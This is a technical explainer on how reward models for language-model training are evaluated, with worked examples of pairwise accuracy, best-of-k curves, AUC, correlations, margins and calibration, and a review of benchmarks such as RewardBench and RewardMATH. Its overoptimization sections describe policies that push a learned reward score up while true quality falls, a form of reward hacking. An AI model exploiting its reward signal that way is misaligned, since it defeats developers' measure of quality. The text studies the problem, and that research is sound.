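# Metrics for reward models: pairwise accuracy, best-of-k, correlation, margins and calibration

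## What does a reward model do, and what should a test of it predict?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for better responses. Language model developers use this number in place of human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimized is called the "policy".

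Reward models matter most for tasks such as giving advice, where nobody can write a program to check the answer as they could for a maths problem with a known solution. Because a reward model is learned, it makes mistakes, and developers want to know how bad those mistakes are before relying on it. Developers usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher.

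### Training on preference pairs

The training data are comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine ranked responses yield 36 comparisons, each with a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

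To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and divide top and bottom by e^r(A), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

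The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number. Training runs both responses of a pair through the model and computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

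This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Training therefore determines the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of scores for each prompt. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a bug fix that scores 1. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, the InstructGPT team shifted all scores before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

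InstructGPT's reward models matched the preferences of the labelers who produced their training data on 72.4% of comparisons, and those of other labelers on 69.6%. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model can therefore match labelers almost as often as they agree with one another and still be wrong about more than a quarter of their labels.

### Uses of the scores

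The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so all the extra computation happens at the time of use, when every query takes n responses instead of one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

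Policy gradient training changes the policy instead. The training program samples responses, scores them, raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest, then repeats with the updated policy. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are common algorithms of this kind. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines their objective as the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its starting probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

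*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

Under the KL penalty, the open zero point doesn't matter, because two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to the reward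 of every response to a prompt multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The constants don't affect best-of-n selection either, since it only compares responses to one prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no reward model in the training loop. The DPO loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces each response's score with β times the log of the response's new probability divided by its old one. A reward model can still be used to choose the pairs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and took the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. One of the strategies in *BEACON* (2025) does the same with 16 responses and drops any prompt on which all 16 tie. This use is common, but Lambert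 reports that most popular DPO datasets take their labels from a strong language model that rates the responses, and that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 paired responses from a large model with responses from a small one.

### Overoptimization

Selecting responses for high reward model scores also selects for errors that inflate the score. This does little harm when selection is light, but under heavy selection the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization.

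The Reddit study found the effect with human labelers, who compared human-written reference summaries with summaries from a series of policies trained with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The policies' summaries improved at first. With more optimization the labelers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

Mapping such a curve in detail takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the gold score at every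 stage, which required no human labels. Most later experiments on reward model metrics use this setup.

The gold score rose and then fell, for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning alike. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

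Here α is the rate at which the gold score initially rises, and β measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score declined. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

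Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses drifting away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone cannot cause this fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in proxy score would be noise, but the gold score would never fall.

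An imperfect reward model does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. The effect depends on whether the model's errors affect the responses that optimization favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward model whose scores are all wrong by the same constant. Best-of-n selection with this model picks exactly the responses that the true scores would pick. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection at the time of use, where the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

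Gao and colleagues name two weaknesses of the gold-model method. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model better than it would match people. The method also leaves out any gap between what labelers mark as better and what they want. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) brought the method a little closer to real conditions. They reproduced the original results qualitatively with open models, and flipped 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they identified no explicit law for this. Overoptimization itself is well established. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, in selection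 at inference time and even in DPO.

### The KL distance of best-of-n selection

For reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. For best-of-n selection there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

A response's quantile u is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n, so the density of the winner's quantile is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

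With n = 16, log n is 2.77 and (n−1)/n is 0.94, so the distance is about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and only 10 at 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-16 almost always returns the good one, so the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, the maximum for this policy, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n samples, which is usually the case for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

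The formula lets us compare best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning by KL divergence, but equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n selection searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous one ended. They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the run early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

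### What a test should predict

The surest way to judge a reward model is to optimize a policy against it and evaluate the result, but this takes a lot of compute. Training the larger summarization policy in the Reddit study took about 320 GPU-days. Coste and colleagues used some 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which by the formula gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. A developer with a dozen candidate reward models will not want to use that much compute on each. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also observe in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a bad result would not tell the developer where the fault lay, because the training run can go wrong even when the reward model is sound.

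Developers want a score that takes little compute, uses a fixed set of labelled responses, and ranks reward models by the gold scores their policies would reach. The loss in gold score that such a test should predict is called policy regret. Measuring it involves optimizing two copies of the same starting policy with the same method and settings, one against the gold score and the other against the reward model. The regret is the first copy's final gold score minus the second's. (Wen and colleagues use a normalised version.) If training on the gold score lifts a policy's gold score from 0 to 2.0, while training on reward model A lifts it to 1.5 and on reward model B to 0.9, the regrets are 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B. A good test would rank A above B before anyone trained a policy on either.

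A reward model's regret depends on how the model is used. A model that makes errors only on responses far from what the starting policy usually produces may do well at best-of-16 and badly after a long reinforcement learning run. Razin and colleagues point out that policy gradient training applies the reward model to the training prompts and the current policy's responses, while best-of-n selection applies it to the prompts that come up in deployment. A benchmark made of other prompts and other models' responses may not represent either use.

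One early candidate for a predictor that takes little compute was loss on held-out pairs. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. Later candidates include pairwise accuracy, accuracy at picking the correct response out of several, correlation with gold scores, the size of the gaps between scores, and calibration, meaning whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Each metric is tested by how closely its ranking of reward models matches their ranking by policy regret, and results for best-of-n selection may not hold for reinforcement learning.

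## How does each metric score the same responses?

Suppose a policy writes five responses to one prompt, A to E in order of gold score, and four reward models score them:

| Response | Gold score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
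| E | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks A to D in the right order but gives its top score to E, the worst response. Model 2 gives its top score to A, the best response, but ranks the other four in reverse order. Model 3 ranks all five correctly, with very small gaps between its scores. Model 4's scores are Model 3's multiplied by 100. A benchmark would repeat each calculation below over hundreds or thousands of prompts and average the results.

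### Pairwise accuracy

Five responses form ten pairs, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with r(better) > r(worse). Model 1 is right on the six pairs among A to D and wrong on the four that include E, so its accuracy is 60%. Model 2 is right only on the four pairs that include A, so its accuracy is 40%. Although Model 1 is more accurate, best-of-5 selection returns the worst response with Model 1 and the best with Model 2. Models 3 and 4 both have 100% pairwise accuracy.

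Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally. Model 1 scores E above both A and D, and each counts as one wrong pair, although the gap in gold score is 1.0 between A and E and only 0.2 between D and E. The result also depends on which pairs the benchmark contains. If it contained only the pair A and E, Model 1 would get 0% and Model 2 would get 100%.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat ties. In the *RMB* benchmark, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) require the better response to score strictly higher, so a tie is an error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) counts half an error when one of the two scoring functions has a tie and the other does not. A reward model that gives every response the same score would have 0% accuracy under the first rule and 50% under the second.

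Exact ties are rare when a reward model outputs a decimal number, but common when a chatbot judges responses by giving marks out of 100. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and tied on 66.5% of pairs of similar candidates. GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs where neither it nor the labels had a tie. Counting unresolved ties as half right lowered the figure to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

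### Best-of-k accuracy and exact match

Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best of k candidates outscores every other candidate. For each prompt, the formula in RMB compares the best candidate with each of the others, assigns a 1 if the best candidate scores higher and a 0 if it doesn't, and multiplies the results, so a single 0 means the prompt fails. With all five responses as candidates, Model 1 fails and Models 2, 3 and 4 pass.

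Smaller candidate sets show how the ranking of Models 1 and 2 reverses. Here is the share of all possible sets of k responses from which each model picks the best member:

| k | Model 1 | Model 2 | Models 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At k = 2, this is pairwise accuracy. As k grows, a random set becomes more likely to include E, which makes Model 1 choose badly, and more likely to include A, which makes Model 2 choose well.

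Scores for different k are not directly comparable, because random guessing succeeds with probability 1/k. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three incorrect ones for most prompts, so chance is 25%, against 50% for pairs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow different users' preferences, reports both pairwise and best-of-four accuracy for the same responses. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all three comparisons right only 34% of the time (0.7 cubed). The higher figure suggests that its errors cluster, with several on some prompts and none on others.

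The choice of losers matters too. In RMB, a "winner" only needs a higher gold score than at least two other responses, so it may not be the best response. Model 1 would pass a test of A against B, C and D but fail a test of B against C, D and E.

Exact match, the share of prompts on which the reward model orders every pair correctly, is stricter still. Models 3 and 4 pass. Models 1 and 2 fail, and Model 2 gets no credit for its correct top choice. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested Chinese-language reward models on five responses per prompt. On prompts from public datasets, the best existing model had 75.4% pairwise accuracy and 32.9% exact match. The paper's own model reached 85.7% and 50.8%.

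Exact match is useful when the full order matters, such as when building a ranked training set. For best-of-n selection, it penalises errors that don't affect the result, such as swapping D and E when the user receives only A.

### The best-of-k curve

Best-of-k accuracy records whether the reward model picked the best response, but not how bad a wrong pick was. Picking B instead of A lowers the gold score by 0.2, while picking E lowers it by 1.0. The best-of-k curve reflects this difference because it plots the average gold score of the selected response against k. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws such curves in its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with 32 responses per prompt and a correctness check as the gold score.

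An evaluator doesn't need to sample k new responses for every point. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes the usual shortcut, which draws one fixed pool of n responses and averages over all the subsets of size k. Number the pool from the lowest reward model score (j = 1) to the highest (j = n). The response in position j wins if the subset includes it and the other k − 1 members all come from the j − 1 positions below it. Therefore

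P(response j wins) = C(j−1, k−1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each probability by the response's gold score and adding up gives the height of the curve at k. For Model 1 at k = 2, E wins four of the ten possible draws, A wins three, B two, C one and D none. The average gold score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.51.

| k | Model 1 | Model 2 | Models 3 and 4 |
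|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model 1's curve rises very slightly at k = 2 and then falls to zero, which is a small example of overoptimization. Models 3 and 4 have the highest curve any reward model could achieve with these responses.

Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers:

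- The maximum is the highest point on the curve. It is 0.51 for Model 1 and 1.00 for the others.
- The end score is the height at the largest k, here 0 for Model 1 and 1.00 for the others. An end score below the maximum means that the curve has turned down.
- The loss is the squared gap between the gold score of the selected response and that of the best response in the same draw, averaged over draws and over all values of k. It is 0.47 for Model 1, 0.09 for Model 2 and 0 for Models 3 and 4.

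A reward model whose curve peaks at k = 4 and then falls sharply gets the same maximum as one whose curve stays level after that peak, so a developer who plans to use k = 32 needs more than the maximum. Of the three numbers, only the loss separates Model 2 from Models 3 and 4, because it includes Model 2's poor choices at small k.

The highest possible curve shows how much of a shortfall comes from the reward model. With right-or-wrong labels, the curve's height at k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, found a correct image among 16 samples for 75.6% of prompts, but the model that chose among them picked a correct one for only 58.8%.

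A related measure, which Landesberg calls the recovery rate, puts the selected response on a scale where 0 is a random pick and 1 is the best pick:

recovery = (gold score of selected − average gold score) / (best gold score − average gold score).

At k = 5, recovery is −1 for Model 1 and 1 for the other three. Wen and colleagues use the same quantity in their study of policy regret and call it "Bo5". They compute the ratio for each prompt and then take the mean, whereas Landesberg divides the average gain by the average possible gain. Wen's method gives a prompt whose responses are almost equally good as much weight as one where the choice matters a lot.

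### Area under the ROC curve

When the gold labels are "correct" and "incorrect", evaluators often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They treat the reward model as a classifier that accepts every response scoring above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the threshold falls. The AUC is the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so a random scorer gets 0.5.

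Suppose A and B are correct and the other three responses are incorrect. Model 1 ranks A and B above C and D but below E, so it ranks the correct response higher in four of the six correct-incorrect pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. Model 2 ranks A first and B last, so it does this in three of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.50. But if only A counts as correct, Model 1 gets 0.75 and Model 2 gets 1. Turning graded quality into a yes-or-no label can therefore reverse the ranking of two reward models, depending on the cutoff.

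For a single prompt, AUC is pairwise accuracy restricted to pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. If the evaluator pools responses to different prompts into one curve, AUC also depends on how scores compare across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the level of each prompt's scores. Frick and colleagues therefore first rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The scores from models 3 and 4 both become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

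### Correlation with gold scores

Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between reward model scores and gold scores is to a straight line:

Pearson = covariance(r, gold) / (standard deviation of r × standard deviation of gold).

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Model 1 has a correlation of 0.04 and Model 2 has −0.04, so their scores have almost no linear relation to the gold scores. Models 3 and 4 both have 0.997, just short of 1, because their scores are evenly spaced and the gold scores are not.

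Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks. Model 1 puts E four places too high and each of the others one place too low, so Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20. Model 2 has B and E three places out and C and D one place out, which is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 again. With n = 5, both have a Spearman correlation of exactly 0, although they would give a user of best-of-5 opposite results.

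Kendall correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Model 1 has (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, Model 2 has −0.2, and Models 3 and 4 have 1. Without ties, Kendall correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so reporting it alongside accuracy over all pairs adds no information. With ties, this relationship can fail. Landesberg uses a version called tau-b that corrects for ties, as do Wen and colleagues.

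Wen and colleagues also tested two less common metrics. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the gold rank of the response the reward model picks, so Model 1 gets 1/5 and the others get 1. The ξ coefficient for n responses is 1 − 3 × (sum of jumps)/(n² − 1), where a jump is the difference in reward-model rank between neighbouring responses when they are sorted by gold score. The jumps add up to 7 for Models 1 and 2, which gives 0.125. Every jump is 1 for Models 3 and 4, which gives 0.5, the highest possible value for five responses.

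In all these cases the evaluator computes the correlation within each prompt and averages over prompts. Some published correlations compare rankings of language models instead. Frick and colleagues use their human preference data to rank 20 language models by how often each one wins, once according to the reward model and once according to people, and then correlate the two rankings. The reward model Athene-RM-70B had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 but agreed with people on only 66.6% of individual pairs. Averaging over thousands of comparisons cancels many of the reward model's errors, which doesn't happen when best-of-n selection chooses among individual responses.

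### Margins and reward variance

The metrics so far either cannot separate Model 3 from Model 4 or barely use the size of the scores. The reward margin uses the size directly. For a labelled pair, it is r(better) − r(worse), and the mean margin is its average over pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, looks at the distribution of margins as well as accuracy and AUC.

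Reward variance is the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score for that prompt, with responses weighted by how likely the policy is to write them. The table's values are for a policy that writes all five equally often. The table also includes σ(r(A) − r(E)), the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats E.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
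| Mean margin | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Reward variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Probability that A beats E | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Models 3 and 4 rank every pair of responses the same way. When converted to probabilities, however, their scores put the preference between A and E at almost 50/50 for Model 3 and nearly certain for Model 4. Some training algorithms use the size of scores as well as their order, so this difference can affect training even though it never affects best-of-n selection.

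A mean margin is hard to interpret without the accuracy because it can hide errors. Model 1 ranks six pairs correctly, with margins that add up to 5.0, and four pairs wrongly, with margins that add up to −5.0, so its mean margin is zero. Increasing the gap between its scores for A and D would make the mean positive without correcting any of the four errors.

Variance does not detect errors, because it is computed without gold labels. If Model 4's scores were reversed, so that A got 0 and E got 4, its variance would still be 2. Razin and colleagues note that variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. It therefore measures the typical size of the margin, ignoring its sign.

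Variance also depends on the policy. Suppose one policy writes only A and E, half the time each, and another writes only C and D, also half the time each. Model 4's scores have a variance of 4 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second. A benchmark that collects responses from many other models can't estimate either variance, so developers have to sample from the policy they plan to train.

Multiplying scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so the factor of 100 between the scores of Models 3 and 4 becomes a factor of 10,000 between their variances. Researchers usually normalise the scores before comparing variances, as Razin and colleagues do. Normalising on these five responses alone would make the scores of Models 3 and 4 identical. Normalising on a large set of prompts is more informative, because it keeps differences between prompts in how strongly a reward model separates the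 responses.

RewardBench 2 uses margins in a way that avoids the problem of scale. Its "Ties" prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues check that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. If A and B were equally correct, Model 4 would pass the first check and narrowly fail the second, since the gap from B to C and the spread from A to B are both 1. Model 3 would get the same result, because multiplying all the scores changes the gap and the spread by the same factor.

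### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

A reward model is calibrated on preferences if, among all the pairs where it gives one response a 73% chance of winning, that response is better 73% of the time. The two common measures of calibration are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts pairs into bins by the size of the margin. Within each bin, confidence is the average Bradley-Terry probability of the response the reward model prefers, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which that response is in fact better. Then

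ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |accuracy − confidence|.

Model 1's margins come in four sizes, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and each size can serve as a bin. In the 0.5 bin, the model is right on three of four pairs with a confidence of 0.62, a gap of 0.13. The 2 bin has only one pair, D and E, which the model gets wrong with a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 0.88. Weighting each bin's gap by its number of pairs gives an ECE of 0.22.

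The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reward model's probability that one response is better than the other, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if not. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower is better for both metrics.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

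Model 3 ranks every pair correctly but has the worst ECE of the four models, because its average confidence is only 50.5%. The training loss −log σ(margin), computed on held-out pairs, also depends on the scale of the margins. It is 0.68 for Model 3 and 0.17 for Model 4.

ECE depends on how the pairs are binned. Putting all ten pairs into one bin lowers Model 1's ECE from 0.22 to 0.12, because overconfidence on some pairs cancels underconfidence on others. ECE can also be zero for a model with little skill. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model which always predicts the average success rate gets a perfect ECE, since all its predictions land in one bin and match the average there. On a different set of pairs, a reward model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident would have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.21,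 only a little better than guessing.

Whether a model is overconfident also depends on who supplies the labels. The figures above assume that the response with the higher gold score always wins, so any confidence below 100% on a correct pair counts as underconfidence. Human labelers sometimes disagree, which Wen and colleagues simulate by letting the better response win with probability σ(gold difference / 0.5). This gives A an 88% chance of beating E. With these labels, a perfectly calibrated reward model would score the five responses at 2.0, 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and Model 4 would be overconfident on every pair.

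Researchers can also fit the scale before measuring calibration. *WildReward* (2026) converts margins to confidence with σ(a × margin + b), fits a and b on half of the test pairs and computes ECE on the other half. It reports an ECE below 3% for its reward models. Fitting a would cancel the factor of 100 between Models 3 and 4, so this version of ECE tests whether accuracy rises with margin as the fitted curve predicts, not whether the raw scores have a sensible scale. Comparing an ECE computed this way with one computed without the fitting step would therefore be unfair.

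The Bradley-Terry model extends to several candidates by setting each response's probability of being best to e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates. Model 1 therefore gives E a 43% chance of being the best of the five, and Model 4 gives A 64%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) proved in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration on top choices does not imply calibration on partial rankings, such as pairs, or vice versa.

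### Rescaling and labels

Much of the disagreement among these metrics arises because they use different information from the reward model's scores. Accuracy, exact match, the rank correlations and the best-of-k curve use only the order of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n selection also depends only on order, since any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves its choices unchanged. The paper's measure of tail calibration, which checks whether the highest-scored responses to a prompt have high gold scores, is designed to have the same property.

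Pearson correlation stays the same when scores are shifted or rescaled, but a nonlinear transformation can change it. For example, squaring Model 4's scores gives 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0. The order stays the same, but the Pearson correlation drops from 0.997 to 0.956, the mean margin rises from 2 to 8 and the variance rises from 2 to 34.8. A reward model's mean margin can therefore increase without the model getting any better.

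Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the metrics, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, as long as the evaluator computes each metric within prompts. If the evaluator pools raw scores across prompts before computing a correlation or an AUC, constants that differ between prompts can change the result. A constant also matters when a single score is read as a probability, which is how Park and colleagues use process reward models, which score partial solutions to problems. Adding 0.1 to every such score would change the model's calibration.

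The metrics also require different kinds of labels. Choosing the better of two responses is the easiest task for labelers. A full ranking takes more work, and the comparisons behind it may contradict one another. For CHEEMS, annotators compared overlapping groups of three responses, and an algorithm treated responses as tied if their comparisons formed a contradictory cycle. Numerical gold scores are the hardest to provide, and it isn't clear that they exist for human preferences. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that if people only ever compare responses, there may be no meaningful true reward beyond the order those comparisons imply. In experiments with a gold reward model, the model supplies the scores, and in tasks with a correctness check, each response scores 0 or 1.

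| Metric | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Apply an increasing function | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Same | Same | Same | Better response in each pair |
| Best-of-k accuracy | Same | Same | Same | Best of k responses |
| Exact match | Same | Same | Same | Ranking of all responses |
| Best-of-k curve: maximum, end score, loss | Same | Same | Same | Gold score or correctness of every response |
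| AUC within a prompt | Same | Same | Same | Correctness of every response |
| AUC pooled after 0-to-1 rescaling | Same | Same | Can change | Correctness of every response |
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Same | Same | Same | Ranking of all responses |
| Pearson correlation | Same | Same | Can change | Numerical gold score of every response |
| Mean margin | Same | Changes | Can change | Better response in each pair |
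| Reward variance | Same | Changes | Can change | None, but needs the policy's own responses |
| ECE and Brier score on pairs | Same | Can change | Can change | Better response in each pair |

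## Why did benchmarks move from pairs to choosing among several responses?

RewardBench, the first public toolkit for benchmarking reward models, tested them on pairs. Several later benchmarks, including RMB, RewardMATH, RewardBench 2 and RMGAP, test whether a reward model can pick the right response from a longer list. Their designers gave four reasons: scores on parts of RewardBench were close to the maximum, guessing gets half of all pairs right, best-of-n selection usually involves more than two responses, and reward models could tell some pairs apart by style or length. Longer lists directly reduce the score from guessing and are closer to best-of-n selection. Harder pairs could fix the near-maximum scores, and pairs better matched in style and length could remove those clues.

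### RewardBench

Developers used to test reward models on held-out parts of preference datasets. Annotators disagree so often in those datasets that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). *RewardBench* instead uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason someone can check, such as working code and the same code with a bug, so a good reward model should get every pair right.

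The benchmark has 2,985 pairs: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. The overall score also includes older preference test sets at half weight. The best model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0% overall, with 97.3% on reasoning and 76.8% on harder chat.

Some sections of RewardBench soon stopped separating the best models. *AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy on the benchmark's 447 maths pairs had passed 95%. A one-point difference between two models on this section is only four or five pairs. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues say in *reWordBench* that rising scores on standard benchmarks may also partly reflect overfitting.

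The maths pairs also had a flaw that harder problems would not have fixed. People wrote all the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote all the incorrect ones. People skip steps, so their solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the model's. A reward model that preferred short solutions could do well without checking the maths.

### RewardMATH

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to fix this flaw. GPT-4 rewrote each human solution step by step, so that the correct solution looked machine-written too. Each problem pairs this solution with nine incorrect ones from a range of models. The metric is best-of-10 accuracy, so random guessing would score 10%.

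Scores fell sharply, with most reward models reaching about 30% or less, according to *AceMath*. The ranking of the models also changed. One of the top models on RewardBench's maths pairs scored below the model that had come last on those pairs.

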